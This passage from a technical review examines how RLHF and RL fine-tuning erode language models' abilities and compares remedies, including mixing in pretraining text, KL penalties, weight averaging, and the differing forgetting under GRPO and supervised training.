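The smallest model's scores fell on all five tests. The 14B model improved on coding and reasoning, stayed about level on the two exam benchmarks and lost two points in mathematics. This resembles Anthropic's results, in which small models got worse and larger ones improved.

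This can't be credited to the pretrained gradient, because the chat models in the table may have had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Qwen team treat the reinforcement-learning version as a separate, improved model, and their human evaluation compares an SFT version at 7B with both versions at 14B. If the table does show SFT models, then larger models have an advantage even without reinforcement learning, and part of what Anthropic measured may be a general property of fine-tuning.

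In that human evaluation, three annotators ranked the answers to each of 300 Chinese instructions. The 14B model trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat its SFT counterpart. As with PPO-max, the comparison tests the whole procedure, and the Qwen team report no results for a version without the pretrained gradient.

### Other coefficients and current practice

Beaver, the 7B chat model from *Safe RLHF*, is the other documented case here, and the only one apart from InstructGPT with published coefficients:

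| Recipe | KL weight | Text added during PPO | Weight on that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | GPT-3's pretraining data | 27.8 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 0.001 | none | none |
| PPO-max | 0.05 in tests | pretraining data | not given in the paper |
| Qwen | 0.04 | pretraining data | not given |
| Beaver | 0.1 | Alpaca instructions and answers | 8, then 2, then 1 |

The coefficients in the last column can't be compared directly as a measure of how much protection each team wanted, because a coefficient's effect depends on the reward scale and how the loss is averaged. Beaver's term also had a different purpose, since it trained the model on instructions and answers. This helps a model keep what it learned in supervised fine-tuning, but gives much less direct protection to skills that a model practices only on broad web text.

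The newest of these recipes dates from 2023, and all of them use PPO with a learned reward model, so they do not establish what developers do in late 2026. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. In 2026, Song and colleagues published a training system that combines pretraining text with a model's own successful answers in one loss. Their work is not evidence of whether the companies behind the strongest current models still mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning, or ever did.

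## Comparisons with other ways of preventing forgetting

Later studies tested methods that take less compute than mixing in pretraining text to preserve a model's abilities, and examined whether reinforcement learning always damages those abilities as much as it did in InstructGPT.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared eight remedies for forgetting on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They chose it partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could also test replay. Replay means training on old data again while learning something new, as PPO-ptx does.

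Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it against a reward model on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. Most runs used this method instead of PPO. They measured forgetting on SQuAD, DROP, French-to-English translation, and a group of multiple-choice tests that they call common sense (ARC, RACE and PIQA). They compared each score with that of the ShareGPT model, so their figures leave out anything lost in the supervised stage, whereas OpenAI compared its models with the original GPT-3.

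As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common sense improved at first and then fell. The remedies were:

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Needs pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 | no |
| Weight penalty | Charges for moving parameters away from their starting values | no |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | no |
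| Distillation | Charges for changes in the model's predictions | no |
| Weight averaging | Blends the parameters from before and after training | no |
| Moving average | Averages the parameters over the course of training | no |
| KL penalty (tested with PPO) | Deducts from the reward as responses drift | no |
| Replay | Trains on pretraining text at the same time | yes |

Every remedy tested on the main training method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Weight averaging lost less reward than nearly all the others for the same amount of protection. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. With PPO, KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 only partly preserved benchmark performance, and averaging was much more effective. The trade-offs are published as curves, which show the ranking more clearly than the size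 of the gaps.

Averaging is done after training, one parameter at a time. If a parameter was 0.30 before reinforcement learning and 0.50 afterward, a blend with 80% of the trained model sets it to 0.46, and one with 20% sets it to 0.34. The developer can try many blends from one training run, since each takes only a little arithmetic and a round of tests, whereas each new value of γ in PPO-ptx requires another run.

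The best method in the study, heterogeneous model averaging, gives different layers different blends:

1. Train the model on the reward as usual and keep a copy of the starting weights.
2. Divide the network's 26 layers into three parts, the first 8, the middle 9 and the last 9.
3. Have the trained model answer the training prompts, and take about 2,000 answers from among the 5,000 with the highest reward.
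4. Choose an average share α for the whole network, then adjust the shares of the three parts so that the blended model gives those answers the highest probability.
5. Blend each part with its own share.

Step 4 uses the probability of the high-reward answers as a proxy for the reward, which avoids a second round of reinforcement learning. Only three numbers can be adjusted, so there is little room to fit the reward at the expense of everything else. When Lin and colleagues used six or nine parts, the trade-off was slightly worse but still better than with a uniform blend.

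They recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting the reward. In their formula, α is the trained model's share, so the blend would be 80% starting model. It would be surprising if that blend kept all the reward, so α may have been the starting model's share in the experiments.

Lin and colleagues explain why averaging works using a simplified classifier that relies on many weak clues, each of which sometimes fails. Blending two models that use different clues for similar tasks makes them more reliable, because their clues seldom fail together. The researchers argue that the early layers of a language model handle things that all tasks share, such as the representation of words, so blending should help most there. Blending only the first eight layers did raise both the reward and the benchmark scores. However, the proof covers only the classifier and extends to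 language models only by analogy.

Averaging may also repair damage that the KL penalty misses, because it shrinks every parameter change, whichever prompts the change affects. In the toy model with parameters *a* and *s*, a half-and-half blend after ordinary reward training gives *a* = *s* = 0.5, the same result as doubling β. But if *a* has drifted to −1 and *s* to 1, the KL penalty on customer prompts is zero, while a half-and-half blend still halves the drift and raises the right answer's probability in the benchmark context from 0.77 to 0.85.

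Lin and colleagues also applied their method to two finished chat models from the Zephyr family, which were trained directly on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For Zephyr-7B-β, the blend raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, the BLEU score from 36.55 to 37.23, and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's own from 8.10% to 9.32%. The gains for a version built on Google's Gemma were similar or smaller. It is encouraging that nothing got worse for either model, but the published table omits the scores from before preference training, so it doesn't show what share of the loss the blend recovered.

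### How fair the test of replay was

Lin and colleagues attribute replay's poor results to the size of the pretraining collection. Their reward training used 400 million tokens, and they replayed up to four times as much pretraining text, or 1.6 billion of the collection's 1.2 trillion tokens. They give this share as about 0.03%, which is the figure for 400 million tokens; the correct share is 0.13%. A sample that small could easily contain too little of the text that supports a given skill.

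InstructGPT's 2 million passages came to about 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining text by the earlier estimate, roughly ten times the share Lin and colleagues used. Their mixture was also lighter. They set the strength of replay only by the amount of text, with no separate coefficient, so pretraining tokens outnumbered the others by at most four to one. InstructGPT's ratio was at least about 16 to 1, and it also multiplied the pretraining loss by a coefficient, γ, of 27.8. The Qwen team also found that too small a coefficient does little to reduce the alignment tax.

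The replay runs did not use PPO either. Lin and colleagues ran their sampling method until the reward levelled off, collected the best answers from all the rounds, and retrained the starting model on that fixed set with pretraining text added. So the model learned by imitating selected answers, and no step pushed it away from bad ones.

In the study, averaging beat a modest amount of replay at a 3B scale and needed neither the pretraining data nor extra training, but this doesn't show that it beats PPO-ptx. Replay did best on SQuAD and DROP, the type of test OpenAI used to choose γ, but it fell behind averaging on translation, where InstructGPT's heavier mix recovered about three-quarters of the lost few-shot performance.

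The PPO runs are further evidence that a KL penalty has uses besides protecting benchmark scores. Across more than 20 runs, lowering the penalty weight to 0.05 raised the final reward, but at lower weights the models collapsed before they reached their highest reward. Collapsing models suddenly refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence.

### When reinforcement learning forgets very little

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can leave a model's other abilities almost unchanged even when no pretraining text is mixed in. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (exam questions) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target number).

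The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (five, here) and scores each by how far its reward lies above the group's average. For comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on correct answers written by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the trained task and the drop as the average fall on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. For the two larger models, in percentage points:

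| Model | Trained on | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop means the other scores rose slightly. In a separate test of chat quality, supervised training on Countdown cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to 0%, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%.

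Chen and colleagues explain the difference by where the training text comes from. Supervised training raises the probability of text that someone else wrote, including text to which the model gives very low probability, so the model may have to change a lot. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers the model already produces. They illustrate this with a probability curve that has one hump for old knowledge and another for a new task. When they moved the second hump by training on samples from the target, the old hump lost probability. When they used the model's own samples, the second hump moved and the old one stayed largely intact.

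They then tested other explanations. Removing the KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.05, made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers to a group average, reduced the gains but kept forgetting low in most cases. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of every pass. Using only answers from the initial model did not work, so the answers have to be regenerated as the model changes.

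The KL experiment shows that reinforcement learning on these tasks doesn't need a KL penalty to avoid forgetting, but it doesn't test whether a strong penalty would help where forgetting is severe. The penalty in the experiment was weak. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by *e*<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, so removing the penalty should matter little.

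A model may get this protection without training on fresh text of its own. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO's clipping to supervised training on a fixed set of mathematics solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.7 on seven other tests before training, 50.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 59.3 after fine-tuning with clipping.

### Why plain PPO forgot so much

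InstructGPT's plain PPO models also trained on their own responses, yet the 175B model lost 17.8 points on few-shot SQuADv2. The SFT baseline, which trained on text written by human labelers, lost only 3.9. So training on a model's own outputs can't be enough to prevent forgetting, although Chen and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

The type of reward is one likely reason. Chen and colleagues' reward is the same for every correct answer, however the model words it. If all five answers in a group are right, none is above the average, and GRPO makes no change. OpenAI's reward model gives almost every response a different score, so training can always push the model toward higher-scoring responses, including longer answers or a more careful tone. These changes lower scores based on word overlap.

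Their own results offer some evidence for this. IFEval is the task closest to what OpenAI wanted from InstructGPT, because it rewards the form of a response. It caused the most forgetting in the Llama model, with a drop of 3.4 points under GRPO and 7.7 under REINFORCE, though both drops are far smaller than plain PPO's.

The starting models also differed. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting from finished chat models, so the drops they report don't include any skill those models had already lost in changing from text predictors to assistants. In InstructGPT, reinforcement learning made most of that change, after a light round of supervised tuning.

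A larger change may bring more forgetting even when a model learns from its own outputs. In the two-hump simulation, the new task's hump normally started 3 units from its target, but when it started 4 to 6 units away, reinforcement learning began to erode the old hump too. Measurements on real models support the link between change and forgetting less firmly than *RL's Razor* had suggested. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence from the starting model and forgetting on the 1B and 1.5B models, and the supervised method that diverged more did not always forget more.

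Differences in prompts and tests may also explain some of the contrast. The newer runs made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts for a single task, while OpenAI reused a larger and more varied set about eight times. Most of the newer tests check whether an answer is correct, not how closely its words match a reference. A team could separate these causes by training one base model with PPO twice, once with a reward model and once with checkable answers, and giving both versions the same few-shot tests. Chen and colleagues did not run this comparison or try pretraining text.

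### Pretraining text in a small reasoning model

Song and colleagues added pretraining text to reinforcement learning and measured both the benefit and the cost. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, then taught it logic puzzles. In one puzzle, ten people live on different floors of a tower, and the model must work out from clues who lives where. The model earns a reward only if it places everyone on the right floor.

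Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on worked solutions from a 510-million-token puzzle collection, mixed into the last part of pretraining. Song and colleagues call this kind of training on selected text midtraining. Each reinforcement learning update then combined 512 of the model's own responses with 8 or 32 more worked solutions. The Base setting used puzzles with 8 or 9 people and ran for 6,000 updates. The Extended setting added puzzles with 10 or 11 people and ran for 12,000 updates.

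To test retention, they repeated eight of these runs with pretraining text in every update. The loss in the table is the model's average error in predicting held-out pretraining text, so lower is better. The benchmark score averages five general tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Setting | Midtraining tokens | Solutions per update | Loss before RL | Loss after RL, no text | Loss after RL, with text | Benchmarks, no text | Benchmarks, with text |
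|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 534M | 8 | 2.538 | 2.570 | 2.542 | 41.66 | 42.13 |
| | 534M | 32 | 2.538 | 2.575 | 2.535 | 41.65 | 41.98 |
| | 2.14B | 8 | 2.540 | 2.572 | 2.545 | 41.93 | 42.08 |
| | 2.14B | 32 | 2.540 | 2.571 | 2.537 | 42.01 | 41.85 |
| Extended | 534M | 8 | 2.538 | 2.613 | 2.546 | 41.60 | 42.25 |
| | 534M | 32 | 2.538 | 2.617 | 2.537 | 41.24 | 41.90 |
| | 2.14B | 8 | 2.540 | 2.605 | 2.549 | 41.63 | 42.00 |
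| | 2.14B | 32 | 2.540 | 2.601 | 2.539 | 41.67 | 41.95 |

The added pretraining text lowered the loss in all eight configurations. It removed 84% to 89% of the increase when updates contained 8 worked solutions, and all of it when they contained 32. The difference makes sense because Song and colleagues set the pretraining text at about 10% of the solutions' tokens, so updates with 32 solutions also had about four times as much pretraining text.

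These amounts are very small. A worked solution averages about 640 tokens including its prompt, so even the larger amount was at most about 2,000 tokens per update. That is roughly one full InstructGPT passage for 512 responses, whereas OpenAI used eight passages for every response.

The added text also lowered puzzle scores in 22 of 24 comparisons. Song and colleagues tested the four configurations on Base puzzles, Extended puzzles, and 12-person puzzles that the Extended models had never seen. On each set they measured accuracy, the chance that one answer is right, and coverage, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is. The other two comparisons showed small gains, both in the Extended runs with the most midtraining text and 32 solutions per update. The paper shows the sizes of the losses only in a chart.

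In InstructGPT, too, the pretraining text lowered the quantity that the model was training to increase, but labelers barely noticed the loss of reward. Several differences affect how the two costs compare:

- **Reward.** InstructGPT's users may have lost nothing if the missing reward came from overrated answers. A puzzle has a checkable answer, and a fall in accuracy means fewer solved puzzles.
- **Size.** The model has about a tenth as many parameters as the smallest InstructGPT. A small network has less room to learn puzzles without disturbing what it knows about ordinary text, or the reverse.
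- **Algorithm.** Song and colleagues used MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight on prompts that the model seldom solves. They had no KL penalty, and the token mixture took the place of γ. They also tried giving the worked solutions a coefficient of their own, and the best value varied from one configuration to another.

The benefit was small as well, because reinforcement learning without the text lowered the benchmark average by at most 0.6 points. Adding the text raised it by 0.34 points on average. The model was also too weak to lose much, since it scored 28.65% on MMLU before any puzzle training, and guessing gets 25%.

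Pretraining text helped far more in the supervised stage. When Song and colleagues trained on the puzzle collection alone after pretraining, two passes at the learning rate that later gave the best puzzle results raised the loss from 2.537 to 12.356 and cut the benchmark average from 42.37 to 35.05. When they instead mixed about the same number of puzzle tokens into the end of pretraining, the loss was 2.539 and the average 42.14. This required no additional pretraining text, since the model still had to train on that text anyway.

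They also tested a 0.76B model with more realistic data. During reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they mixed in up to 5% of tokens from a collection of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning examples. Mathematics accuracy barely fell, and the model predicted held-out text from the collection better than before, but coding accuracy fell as the share of text grew. None of the KL penalties they tried matched this combination of mathematics accuracy and text prediction, and the strongest one substantially reduced mathematics accuracy, much as in OpenAI's β sweep.

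Mixing in text also helped with later training. In a further round of training on coding problems with no added text, the models previously trained with the mixture started with lower coding accuracy than a conventionally trained model but finished with higher accuracy. A small loss on the current task may therefore be acceptable to a developer who plans several rounds of training.

### When retained text is worth its cost

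Mixing in pretraining text is most justified when training would otherwise do serious damage, as in Song and colleagues' separate puzzle stage and InstructGPT's plain PPO. In most of Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, which trained a finished chat model with checkable rewards, the other scores hardly changed, so there was almost nothing for pretraining text to restore. A developer can find out which case applies by first training without the text and running the benchmarks.

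The value of the text also depends on whether it covers the skills at risk. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that sets the amount of replay automatically by comparing the model's loss on new and old text, but the method still needs a replay collection that represents what the model should retain. That collection may not need to be the original pretraining data. Qwen's is not public, and a substitute still reduced forgetting substantially in those experiments. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the model's own samples were enough to replace real pretraining data.

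Plain text may be the wrong kind of text to replay when training chat models. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares sources of replay text while models learn new facts. Other scores fell by an average of 9.2 points when the replay text was generated by the model from no prompt, and by 7.5 points when it consisted of instructions and their answers. The gain on the new facts was nearly the same. This difference may help explain InstructGPT's weak zero-shot recovery, because web passages contain few direct requests. All three of these 2026 results come from further pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to PPO.

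The performance loss probably shrinks as models grow. *Forgetting in Language Models* argues that a model with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. That would fit the InstructGPT results on truthfulness with the question-and-answer prompt, where mixing in pretraining text removed most of the 1.3B model's gain but little of the 175B model's. If so, a 124M model's losses on puzzles would be a poor guide to what a large model would lose.

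Weight averaging is the obvious alternative to PPO-ptx where it works, because it needs no pretraining text and no second training run. No one has directly compared the two by averaging a plain PPO model with its starting model at several ratios, training PPO-ptx from the same starting model with InstructGPT's proportions of text, and measuring both on reward, human preference and benchmarks. Lin and colleagues came closest, but they used much less pretraining text and a different training algorithm.
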